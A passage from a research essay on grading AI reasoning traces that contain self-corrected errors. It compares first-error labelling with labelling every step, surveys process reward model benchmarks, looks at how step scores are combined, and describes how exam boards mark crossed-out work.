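Jia and colleagues restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction, but they suggest an extension in an appendix. A grader would redraw the trace as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to whatever depends on it, delete the retracted claims, and judge what remains. Labels could then return from 0 to 1. For the pen-price example, they would be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, provided that withdrawing the 28 also deletes the $25.20 that came from it. Jia and colleagues say their model could do this in principle, but they report no experiment to support it.

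### The case for stopping at the first error

Stopping at the first error saves work. In the pen-price example, an annotator reads two steps instead of six, and the saving is much larger in a trace with a hundred steps. Finding the first error is still difficult, though. OpenAI admitted only annotators who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of a set of trial questions, and ProcessBench needed up to five experts per solution. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, experts agreed fairly well on whether there was an error and much less well on where it was.

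Grading only to the first error also spares annotators from deciding which error mattered most. Yeadon and colleagues avoided that judgment because they considered it less reliable. They add that the first false step marks where the written argument stops being sound, which is useful to know even if the final answer is still correct.

The strongest argument for grading only to the first error is that the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. One annotator could call step 3 of the pen-price example correct because the arithmetic is valid, and another could call it incorrect because the price is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give a similar case, in which a solution miscalculates *x* as 2 instead of 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2. They chose to locate only the earliest error for this reason. Anyone who grades the later steps needs an extra rule about how errors spread and when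 they stop, and different rules give different grades.

First-error labels also help in training because they show where a failed solution went wrong. A model trained only on whether final answers are correct must infer the location of each error, and on hard problems nearly every solution contains one. Lightman and colleagues believe that labeling the exact location explains much of their model's advantage.

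These arguments are all more persuasive for short solutions than for long traces. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution if every step has the same chance *p* of being wrong. The first error then falls at step *t* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*t* − 1), and a trace of *T* steps has no error with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an error rate of 2% per step, a six-step solution has an 89% chance of containing no errors. For a trace of 112 steps, the average in one of the samples described earlier, the chance is only 10%.

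Real error rates aren't constant, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a grader who asks whether a long trace contains any error will usually answer yes, for good and bad solvers alike. The location of the first error also becomes less useful. A first error at step 10 of 112 leaves 102 steps ungraded, and those may include the whole argument that produced the answer.

### What happens to repaired traces

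A trace in Yang and colleagues' paper shows how much grading only to the first error can leave out. The problem gives distances and times for five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 to find Briana's speed and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using that figure and puts Carla second. At step 8, it rechecks the speeds and wrongly confirms them. At step 9, it identifies the inverted division, and by step 11 it gives the right answer, Briana.

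The prefix labels are four 1s followed by seven 0s. If the model had stopped at step 8 and answered Carla, the first error would still be at step 5. The labels don't distinguish the check that failed at step 8 from the check that worked at step 9.

In the test mentioned earlier, three process reward models accepted very different shares of repaired solutions. Yang and colleagues also ran the models on a second set of solutions with right answers and no false steps. The first two columns of figures below give the share of each set that the models accepted. The last two combine those shares into a harmonic mean, first assuming that a grader should pass repaired solutions and then assuming that it should fail them.

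| Model | Accepted, no error | Accepted, repaired error | Score if repaired solutions should pass | Score if they should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 93 | 21 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 72 | 57 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 40 | 76 |

The ranking reverses. Yang and colleagues take the first view and conclude that process reward models are less effective on reasoning that includes reflection. On the second view, which is what first-error grading implies, MathShepherd is the best of the three and Qwen the worst. (These aren't ProcessBench scores, because the models didn't have to say where the error was.)

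A grader that follows the convention perfectly would accept no repaired solutions, since every one contains a false step. A low acceptance rate for them is therefore not a fault in itself. Yang and colleagues asked whether the solution was correct, which is a different question from whether it contains an error. A solution that contains an error can be correct only if it recovers, and the convention developed around solutions that mostly didn't.

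These models may still have applied the convention poorly. MathShepherd also rejected 21% of the solutions that had no error at all, so some of its rejections of repaired solutions probably had nothing to do with the repaired mistake. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, it exactly located only 18.0% of errors. Those were different solutions, but a model that locates errors so poorly is unlikely to have rejected 73% of the repaired solutions by spotting the right step each time.

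The model's training also makes the convention a poor explanation. It was trained on labels that estimated how often a step leads to the right final answer, so a successful repair should score well.

Qwen's high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret, because it may have detected the repairs or missed the errors. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues on the individual steps of 800 solutions, only 63.4% of the steps Qwen approved were correct, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

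Other differences between the two sets could have widened the gap. A solution that corrects a mistake is likely to be longer than one without a mistake, and each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. The rule for combining step scores also matters, but Yang and colleagues don't state which one they used for this test. With a product or a minimum, one low score is enough to reject a solution. When only the last step's score counts, a model that detects the correction can still accept the solution.

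Step scores would largely show how a model treats a repaired trace. On the pen-price example, a model that follows the convention should give step 1 a high score and every later step a low one. A model that recognises the repair should give low scores to steps 2 and 3 and high scores again from step 4. A model that misses the error will give high scores throughout, and one that simply scores too harshly will give low scores to some correct steps. A single accept or reject hides these differences, so a study of repaired traces should report the score for each step.

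Training on data that stops at the first error doesn't necessarily make a model reject repairs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on PRM800K and ran a step-level test in which a genuine correction counts as a correct step. The model approved 96.3% of the correct steps. It was lenient in general, since only 64.0% of the steps it approved were correct. Still, it hadn't learned to reject every step after a mistake, which makes sense if its training data contained little or no information about those steps.

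Yang and colleagues also measured how a process reward model's performance changes when its training labels stop at the first error. They trained one version on labels for every step and another on the same solutions with all labels after the first error removed. Each version then picked the best of 64 candidate solutions to each test problem. On 500 MATH problems, the version trained on all the labels picked a right answer 79.2% of the time and the other version 78.0%, a difference of six problems. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

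Part of that small difference may come from the amount of data, because truncation leaves fewer labels. When the researchers added solutions to restore the number of labels, the truncated version matched the full version on the MATH problems, at 79.2%. On the AIME it fell to 16.7%, two problems behind. Later labels may therefore help most on hard problems, where traces are longer and contain more reflection, but a gap of two problems is too small to establish this.

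## Grading every step, including those after the error

A grader who continues past the first error has to decide when that error makes later steps wrong and when it no longer does. Yang and colleagues wrote a rule for each case. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if it adds no new mistake. Under error cessation, a later step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

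In the pen-price example, step 2 is false, and step 3 is wrong because it takes ten per cent of the false total. Step 4 corrects the total, and steps 5 and 6 use the corrected figure. The labels are therefore 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, whereas first-error grading gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The trace about the five runners, described earlier, shows what the extra labels add. Its eleven steps are labeled 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Steps 7, 8 and 9 all begin with "Wait", but only step 9, which finds the mistake, gets a 1.

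Yang and colleagues give a judge the rules in a prompt, along with the correct final answer. The prompt is harsher than the rules in one respect. Read literally, it requires a 0 for any step after an error that neither offers a new idea nor makes a correction, even if the step doesn't build on the error. If the model had written "The question asks for the price of 18 pens" after step 3, that remark would get 0 despite being true and harmless.

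The prompt also has a separate rule for the last step, which gets 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the pen-price trace never corrected the 28 but still ended with "The answer is $21.60", the last step would get 1, although no earlier step supports that figure.

A silent recovery gets nearly the same labels as an explicit retraction. If the model skips step 4 and takes ten per cent of 24 in step 5, step 5 no longer builds on the error, so the five remaining labels are presumably 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. These labels show that the reasoning returned to a correct figure, but not whether the model acknowledged its mistake.

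### The dispute over step 3

A grader could instead judge each step only on whether it follows from the steps before it. Step 3 then passes, and the labels become 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Passing step 3 penalizes the model only once for one error and keeps the label on the step that someone would have to fix. But it also approves a wrong price. This matters because developers use process reward models to guide a solution as a model writes it. Yang and colleagues, for example, sample eight candidates for each step and continue from the one with the highest score. A grader that approves step 3 would help carry the wrong total forward.

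Published conventions differ on steps like this one. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow mathematics competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to earn full points. They count any step derived from a mistake as wrong and explicitly reject "error carried forward" marking, in which a student loses marks for a mistake but not for its consequences. *STEPS* (2026) does almost the opposite for failed solutions. Its annotator, a language model, has to identify root-cause errors and ignore their downstream effects, so it would not mark step 3 as an error.

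*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first error, for much the same reason that ProcessBench locates only the earliest error. That works for a dataset about where errors begin, but it also discards every retraction.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as incorrect if it uses the error to reach an intermediate conclusion, rule out an option or choose an answer, but as correct if it merely restates the current position. Step 3 is incorrect because it uses the 28 to work out a price. A line between steps 2 and 3 reading "So the six groups cost 28" would be correct, whereas the prompt by Yang and colleagues would give it 0.

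A third label, for steps that are valid in isolation but rest on a false premise, would settle much of this. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a step an accumulation error, and a step with a fault of its own a native error. To tell them apart, a language model first lists each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those premises. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps to find valid steps that depend on false ones. Checking steps against their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

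In the pen-price example, step 2 is a native error, step 3 is an accumulation error and the rest are correct. With this third label, users can count accumulation errors as wrong to get the stricter labels or as right to get the local ones. A plain 0 for step 3 would not show why the step was marked wrong.

Retractions make it harder to trace which steps depend on which. Step 4 mentions the 28 to reject it, so a program that linked steps by shared numbers would connect step 4 to the error. *SIRCA* (2026), a method for finding the causes of failures in AI agents, includes shared numbers and file names in its measure of how strongly one step depends on another. On a trace with retractions, that measure alone could make a correction look like a continuation of the error. The definition of a premise that Mukherjee and colleagues use avoids this problem, because verifying that 6 × 4 is 24 doesn't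 require step 2.

### A process reward model trained on these labels

Yang and colleagues used their rules to collect 1.7 million labelled samples and trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on each step of the 800 solutions mentioned earlier. Of the steps it approved, 85.0% were right (its precision), and it approved 80.6% of all the right steps (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.828. The best rival, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had a recall of 97.2% but a much lower precision, and its F1 score was 0.768.

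Qwen's model has a less impressive score than it seems, because a grader that approved every step could have scored almost as well. Another model in the test approved 99.4% of the right steps with a precision of 61.3%, which is possible only if no more than about 62% of all the steps were right. Approving every step would therefore have earned a score of as much as 0.76, and Qwen's model barely beat that. The new model did reject many false steps.

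Part of the gain nevertheless comes from agreement about rules, because the test labels follow the same convention as the new model's training data. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators produced the test labels, and the annotators had trained on the prompt that contains the two rules. They reviewed o1's score and explanation for each step and accepted 96.3% of them as reasonable. That rate may be high partly because seeing a plausible verdict first inclined the annotators to accept it.

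The rival models were trained on other conventions. PRM800K, for example, has few labels for steps after an error, so it gives a model little guidance on how to treat them. A separate score for the steps up to and including the first error, where the main conventions agree, would have helped. A lead would show better error detection if it appeared on those steps, but might just reflect familiarity with the rules if it appeared only on later ones.

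The other main test doesn't depend on step labels. Each process reward model chose one of 64 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The new model picked a correct answer for 81.6% of the problems and the best rival for 77.8%, a difference of 19 problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the new model and the best rival each picked eight correct answers.

Even this result is only indirect evidence for the two rules. Yang and colleagues ranked the candidates by the score of the last step, and under the judge's prompt, the label for that step depends on whether the final answer is right, so the test mostly measures how well the model recognises a right answer. The amount of data also mattered. A version trained on about a million labels picked a right answer 78.6% of the time, beating the best rival by only four problems.

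The model did have a clear lead on traces written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each AIME problem, the researchers gave the graders ten candidate solutions, of which at most two were right. When the traces were divided at reflective words, the new model chose correctly on 16 problems and the best rival on 11. Dividing them at blank lines gave 15 and 10. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on one writing style or one way of dividing the traces.

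But the new model had also trained on much longer traces than its rivals, which Yang and colleagues regard as a key reason for its better performance. The comparison described earlier best isolates the effect of the labels after the first error. In it, a version trained without those labels, but with as many labels in total, tied on MATH with 64 candidates. With 8 candidates it was behind by eight problems, but with 16 it was ahead by six and with 32 by three. On the AIME it was behind throughout, by one or two problems. The evidence that training on long reflective traces helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that labelling the steps after an error does.

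### Benchmarks that label every step

VisualProcessBench, a test built from questions with images, also has a label for every step. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *VisualPRM* that recent models have begun to correct their own reasoning, so testing a grader only on finding the first error may underestimate it. Over three days, 13 people labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions, marking 16,585 correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral.

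A neutral step contains no reasoning or adds no information. This category could matter for retractions because a bare "Wait, let me check that" might be neutral. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which uses the benchmark, follows earlier work in leaving neutral steps out of the score. If such a line is neutral, then how a grader judges it would not affect the grader's score.

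A benchmark can label every step without containing any repairs. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems, but GPT-4o produced most of the flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct ones, so those solutions don't show how a model notices and retracts its own mistake.

The averages also suggest that *PRMBENCH* seldom marks a step wrong for relying on an earlier error. A solution has 13.4 steps on average, and the first error comes at about step 8. Only about one of the five or six steps after that has an error label. Perhaps the inserted errors rarely affect later steps, or perhaps the labels mark only the steps that GPT-4o changed. In either case, a grader that applied the propagation rule strictly could lose marks on this benchmark.

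### Scoring a grader on all the errors

Once every step has a label, different scoring methods can rank the same graders differently. Suppose three graders mark the pen-price example, whose answer key is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first judges each step locally, the second fails every step from the first error onwards, and the third approves every step.

| Grader | Labels | F1, right steps | F1, false steps | Mean of the two | Balanced F1 |
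|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| First error onwards | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Approves everything | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues report F1 for right steps. On that score, a grader that approves every step gets twice as much as one that applies first-error grading perfectly. F1 for false steps, on which He and colleagues base their score, gives no credit for approving every step. Wang and colleagues average the two F1 scores. Pandit and colleagues use balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of right steps that a grader approves and the share of false steps that it rejects. It has the same formula as the ProcessBench score but counts steps instead of solutions.

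The term "macro-F1" adds to the confusion, because two papers can report it on all errors and mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for the average over right and false steps. He and colleagues calculate F1 for the false sections of each trace separately and then average over traces, so a short trace counts as much as a long one.

It is useful to report first-error accuracy as well, as *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) does for AI agents that search for and compile information. Together, the two scores would show whether a grader finds the first error but misses later ones, or finds most of the errors but misses the first.

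### Long traces in DeltaBench

DeltaBench, by He and colleagues, is a collection of long traces from three early reasoning models (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each trace into sections, and people with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects labelled the sections. Labelling cost about $15 per trace.

The annotators labelled errors, usefulness and correct reflections separately. If a section contained an error, they also recorded the step where it began, an explanation and a correction. Separate labels suit retracted errors well because they preserve information that a single mark for each section would lose. If steps 1 to 3 of the pen-price example formed one section and steps 4 to 6 another, the first section would contain an error but could still count as useful, because the answer depends on the six groups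 from step 1. The second would contain no errors and include a correct reflection.

By these labels, about 27% of the reasoning was redundant. The earlier figure, that about 67.8% of reflections didn't lead to the right answer, also comes from these labels. It needs caution because He and colleagues used an automatic check of the answers to select traces that were likely to contain errors. About 65% of the roughly 16,000 traces they had generated were correct by this check, so the annotated sample was probably much worse than the models' usual work. A reflection in a trace that ends with a wrong answer can hardly have led to the right one, so this selection makes reflection look less useful.

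It isn't clear how much this affects the 67.8%. He and colleagues state that their analysis of reflections covers questions the models answered correctly as well as incorrectly, but they also attribute the figure to the collected traces. The figure is also a poor measure of whether retractions work. A model could correctly retract an arithmetic slip and then fail because of an unrelated mistake, and the reflection would count as useless under this definition. THINK-Bench reports much higher rates because it defines a valid reflection more broadly.

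Graders did badly on DeltaBench. The best grader, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 40.8% for finding the sections with errors. It found 57.2% of them on average, but most of the sections it flagged were correct. Reasoning models had no advantage as graders, and o1-preview scored 27.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own traces.

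The best process reward model scored 29.2% when He et al. set the cut-off for calling a section false at one standard deviation below the average score. With a cut-off based on the lowest 5% of scores, the same model reached 46.5%, higher than the best judge. They consider the second figure an overestimate, because that cut-off forces a fixed proportion of sections to count as wrong. Still, changing only the cut-off moved the result by 17 points, which makes it hard to conclude that judges are better than process reward models at this task.

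### Newer results

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) tested a method called ARES on DeltaBench, using GPT-4o-mini to check whether each claim follows from others. ARES had the highest macro-F1 of the methods tested with that model. A judge that assessed the whole trace at once did poorly, apparently because the traces were so long. He et al. had similarly found that judges got worse as traces got longer, while process reward models, which score one section at a time, performed about the same.

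Stronger models are much better at marking steps. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematicians label all 1,860 steps. GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8% as a judge. Many weaker judges scored below 30% because they approved nearly every step.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 40.8% on DeltaBench, since the scores and the material both differ. The models wrote exam-style proofs, which probably contain far fewer retractions than a raw trace. GPT-5's result therefore shows that a strong judge can check difficult mathematics, but not that it can track which claims a model has withdrawn in a long trace.

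The two benchmarks also differ in how much a judge's rank depends on which errors are counted. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues ranked seven judges by F1 on all errors and by accuracy on the first error, and the two rankings were almost the same. Among the judges that Pandit and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second at labelling every step, with 83.1%, but sixth at finding the first error, with 52.5%. A judge chosen for one task may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

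### Right answers after unsupported steps

Outside mathematics, a false step is often one that the source material doesn't support. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had models answer questions from supplied passages and labelled each step by whether the passages supported it. They call this support context faithfulness and distinguish it from process faithfulness, which is whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer. A trace could accurately show the model's reasoning and still contradict the passages.

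The human-labelled test set contains 437 traces with 2,044 steps. Two annotators labelled each step independently and largely agreed on whether it was supported, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

Self-correction explains some of these. In one example, the passage states that selling an item you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound is fraud. It then accuses Wilton of fraud for selling a bicycle whose condition he knew very little about. The model's first step accepts the accusation. Its second step points out that knowing little about the bicycle isn't the same as knowing it was defective, and the model then chooses the right answer. Under the cessation rule, the first step keeps its error label and the second counts as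 supported.

Other traces reach the right answer without correcting anything. One model was asked about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based, and it used its own knowledge of Swedish geography to settle on Stockholm. The facts were true but weren't in the passages, so the annotators marked that step unsupported. They marked the last step supported, although it repeats that the club is based in Stockholm. Strict propagation might have failed the last step for building on the earlier one. Pham and colleagues instead ask whether the passages support the claims that a step introduces, and one passage does hint at the club's location by calling another club a "Stockholm rival".

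Pham and colleagues don't report how many of the right answers came from self-correction and how many from outside knowledge or luck. They also built the test set from traces on which three automatic judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Those traces are likely to include more borderline steps than usual, and a borderline step may harm the answer less than an obvious mistake.

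## Whether a repaired mistake should lower the score

Step labels show where a trace goes wrong, but people often need a single score for the whole trace, for example to pick the best of several solutions. The rule that combines step scores into that single score also determines how much a repaired mistake lowers it, often without anyone having chosen that penalty.

### Turning step scores into one score

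Suppose a process reward model scores the six steps of the pen-price example 0.95, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The two lowest scores are for the false total and the price calculated from it. A second trace contains the same mistake, unrepaired, and reaches $25.20 in four steps that score 0.95, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15. A third contains no mistake and reaches $21.60 in four steps that score 0.95 each.

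| Rule | No mistake | Repaired mistake | Unrepaired mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 3.80 | 4.00 | 1.35 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Under the minimum, a repair again does not raise the score. The last-step rule gives a repair full credit, because the repaired trace scores the same as the clean one. The mean gives partial credit, but padding raises it. Twenty more steps at 0.95 that only recheck the answer would lift the repaired trace from 0.67 to 0.88. The sum is worse, since it scores the repaired trace above the clean one just for having two more steps.

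The repaired trace has the higher product here only because the model gave the last step of the unrepaired trace a low score. If that step had scored 0.95, the unrepaired trace would have the higher product because it is shorter, as in the earlier example.

Researchers use all of these rules. Jia and colleagues multiply the step scores of models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and take the minimum for models that output other kinds of score. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, average the step scores for most of the models they compare, but use the minimum for one version of the EurusPRM model and the sum for the next. Yang and colleagues use the last step's score. The rule can vary even for the same training method. *SCAN* (2025), which trains process reward models on automatically labelled data, uses the minimum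 in its main experiments, whereas Jia and colleagues multiply when they test the same method. A repaired mistake can therefore remove almost all of a trace's score in one paper and much less of it in another.

The choice of rule may not matter much for ordinary candidates. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on grading answers to questions about images, compared several rules for picking the best of eight solutions. The geometric mean did best or nearly best, and the share of correct steps and the position of the first error gave broadly similar results. But rules that agree on most candidates can still disagree about repaired ones. If the score is the position of the first error divided by the number of steps, the repaired pen-price trace gets 2/6 and the unrepaired one gets 2/4, so the trace with the wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter.

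Voting doesn't remove the problem. *SCAN* also tested a rule that adds up the scores of all candidates with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total, which worked better than picking the single candidate with the highest minimum. Suppose three candidates repair the mistake and answer $21.60, while a fourth answers $25.20 with an error that the model mostly fails to detect, giving it a lowest score of 0.50 and a last score of 0.60. Under this rule, $25.20 wins by 0.50 to 0.30 if the scores added are the minimums, but $21.60 wins by 2.85 to 0.60 if they are the last-step scores.

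### Arguments for and against a penalty

Whether a step is correct is a separate question from what score the trace deserves. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness is an intrinsic property, which later repairs don't change. "6 × 4 = 28" is false even if the trace later corrects it. Someone can accept that and still think the trace deserves full marks, because the customer wants to know whether $21.60 is the right price and whether the working supports it.

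On that view, the main reason not to penalise the trace is that the amended argument is sound. Taking the minimum over only the steps that still stand (1, 4, 5 and 6) gives 0.90, close to the clean trace's 0.95.

Checking is also part of good work. A penalty looks fair when a grader compares the repaired trace with a clean one, but by step 4 a clean trace was no longer possible. The model could either repair the mistake or leave it in, and a score that is the same either way gives no credit for the better choice. (What such scores do in training is a separate matter.)

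Some scoring schemes avoid penalizing exploration for similar reasons. *ABSeeker* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, starts every step at a score of 1.0 so that a reasonable search doesn't lose points for finding nothing. Finding a correct clue adds 0.8, up to a maximum of 2.0, and in the paper's example the step that submits a wrong final answer gets 0. This protection applies only to exploration without an obvious error, so a dead end would be more likely to qualify than a wrong total.

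People who favour a penalty can reply that the mistake is evidence about the solver. A model that writes 6 × 4 = 28 once may do it again, and next time it may not correct it. The repair might also have been luck. One trace can't show whether it was, but a grader with access to the model could rerun it twenty times from the end of step 3. If 19 of the continuations correct the total, the model is good at catching this mistake, and if only two do, the original repair was luck.

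Making and then retracting an error also takes up readers' time and adds to computing costs. But a correct and pointless double-check wastes just as much, so it makes more sense to penalize length directly. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. A step earns credit only if it raises that probability above its previous highest value, and the method uses these credits to divide a length penalty among the steps.

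Suppose the model's probability for $21.60 is 0.50 after step 1, 0.20 after step 2, 0.05 after step 3 and 0.90 after step 4. Steps 2 and 3 earn no credit. Step 4 earns credit for the rise from 0.50 to 0.90, calculated from the logarithms of these probabilities. It earns none for the rise from 0.05 back to 0.50, which only reverses the earlier drop, so a model can't earn extra credit by making a mistake first.

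The remaining argument for a penalty, and the most interesting, is that a repaired mistake is evidence of an unreliable solver. Researchers have partly tested this claim.

### What abandoned steps reveal about the solver

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions, and collected 16 traces per question from each model. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark every step as part of a successful or a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that belong to failed attempts.

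Hard questions produce more failed attempts and more wrong answers, so a simple comparison across questions would mislead. The researchers instead compared each trace only with the same model's other traces on the same question. In all ten models and both subjects, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more likely to be correct. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than trace length or the share of the trace spent reviewing earlier work.

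The fraction also helped to choose between answers. Given 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, picking the attempt with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over picking at random. A majority vote would have been a harder baseline to beat. Still, the model that drew the graphs wasn't given the correct answers and was the weakest of the ten at these problems, so it probably wasn't just identifying the right solutions.

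When nobody knows the answer, a trace with a lot of abandoned work is therefore less likely to be correct than one with little. But this doesn't justify a penalty for retracted errors, because "failed" here means abandoned, not false. Feng and colleagues point out that a trace can reach a wrong answer with every step marked successful. In the pen-price example, the model abandons steps 2 and 3, so the failed fraction is 2/6. The trace that leaves the mistake in and answers $25.20 abandons nothing, so it gets 0, the best possible score. Used alone as a grade, the fraction would rank that trace above the one that corrects the mistake.

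The fraction is also a prediction of whether the answer is right, which a grader who already knows that $21.60 is right doesn't need. The grader might still want to know whether the solver will fail on the next problem. Finding out would require checking whether models that repair many mistakes on the way to right answers do worse on new questions. Comparing attempts at the same question can't establish that.

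The position of the first failed (abandoned) step had little or no correlation with whether the answer was right. An abandoned step isn't always an error, so the result doesn't apply exactly to first-error grading, but it suggests that the position of a trace's first error is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether failed attempts hurt accuracy. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed, then with a short summary in its place. The figures are the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

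| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, a summary worked almost as well, so the harm seems to come from the full text of the failed attempt rather than from information about it. But for GPT-oss-120B, a summary of the first branch helped very little.

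These figures probably overstate the harm in a typical trace. All 240 traces had ended in wrong answers, so going back to an earlier point may help simply by giving the model another try. The study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, found that about four-fifths of false steps never fed into the final answer.

The experiment gives some reason to worry that a retracted error can still mislead the model if it stays in the text. But any harm would appear in the final answer, so if the grade already depends on that answer, deducting more for the error would count the same harm twice.

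### How examination boards mark crossed-out work

School examiners deal with repaired mistakes all the time, and they follow rules set out in public mark schemes. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) and Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) come from two of the boards that set GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at 16. *Key stage 1 mathematics test mark schemes* (2025), from the British government's Standards and Testing Agency, covers optional tests for children of about seven.

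| Situation | AQA | Pearson Edexcel | Standards and Testing Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed out and replaced | Mark the replacement | Mark the replacement | Mark the replacement |
| Crossed out, not replaced | Mark it if legible | Mark it | No marks |
| Right and wrong attempts both left standing | Mark each, but the wrong one loses marks | Mark the one that leads to the answer line | No mark if both are given as answers |
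| Right answer from wrong working | Penalise only if there is no doubt | No marks if this is clear | Full marks |

All three ignore a mistake that the pupil has replaced. In one of the Standards and Testing Agency's worked examples, a pupil called Anna is asked how many people are on a train. She first answers 82, then replaces it with the correct answer, 81, and gets both marks.

AQA's paper has a question very like the pen-price example, in which the pupil multiplies 55 by 6 and takes off 10%. It carries four marks, one each for multiplying, finding a tenth of the total, subtracting it and giving the final answer. A pupil who gets the total wrong can still earn the second and third marks by working correctly from that total.

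Marked this way, the repaired pen-price trace gets four out of four, the same as a trace with no mistake. The trace that answers $25.20 gets three, because 6 × 4 is the right method even though 28 is the wrong result, and the discount step that follows is correct. The last-step rule also gives the repaired trace the same score as the clean one, but it gives the unrepaired trace very little credit. The competition marking that Pandit and colleagues adopt is even harsher on the unrepaired trace, since it gives no credit for steps that follow from a mistake.

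Nothing in a trace is crossed out, so the grader has to decide whether "Wait, 6 × 4 is 24, not 28" counts as crossing out the mistake. It plainly does, because it identifies the old figure and gives a new one. A vaguer correction might leave both figures in place. If so, Pearson Edexcel would mark the working that leads to the final answer, while AQA would deduct marks for the wrong attempt.

A pupil is more likely to lose marks by silently recovering from a mistake than by openly correcting it. If a pupil writes 6 × 4 = 28 and then takes ten per cent of 24, an examiner may suspect that the right answer came from wrong working. The Standards and Testing Agency would give full marks anyway, and AQA gives the pupil the benefit of any doubt. Pearson Edexcel gives no marks when the right answer clearly came from wrong working, but has a senior examiner check such cases.

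The boards also disagree about how to mark work that is retracted but not replaced. If the pen-price trace stopped after "Wait, 6 × 4 isn't 28", an examiner following the GCSE rules would mark the withdrawn work, which could earn three of the four marks, but the trace would earn no marks under the rules for the younger children's test.

Graders of AI systems shouldn't copy all of exam marking. AQA explains that GCSE marking aims to reward positive achievement wherever possible, which suits a test of what a pupil has learned but not a check on whether a calculation is safe to use. Exams also penalize mistakes in other ways. A pupil who takes detours has less time for the remaining questions, and a careless pupil who catches some slips will miss others and lose marks for those. The examiner can therefore be generous about any one repaired mistake, because the whole paper measures reliability,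 and so can the grader of a benchmark with hundreds of problems.

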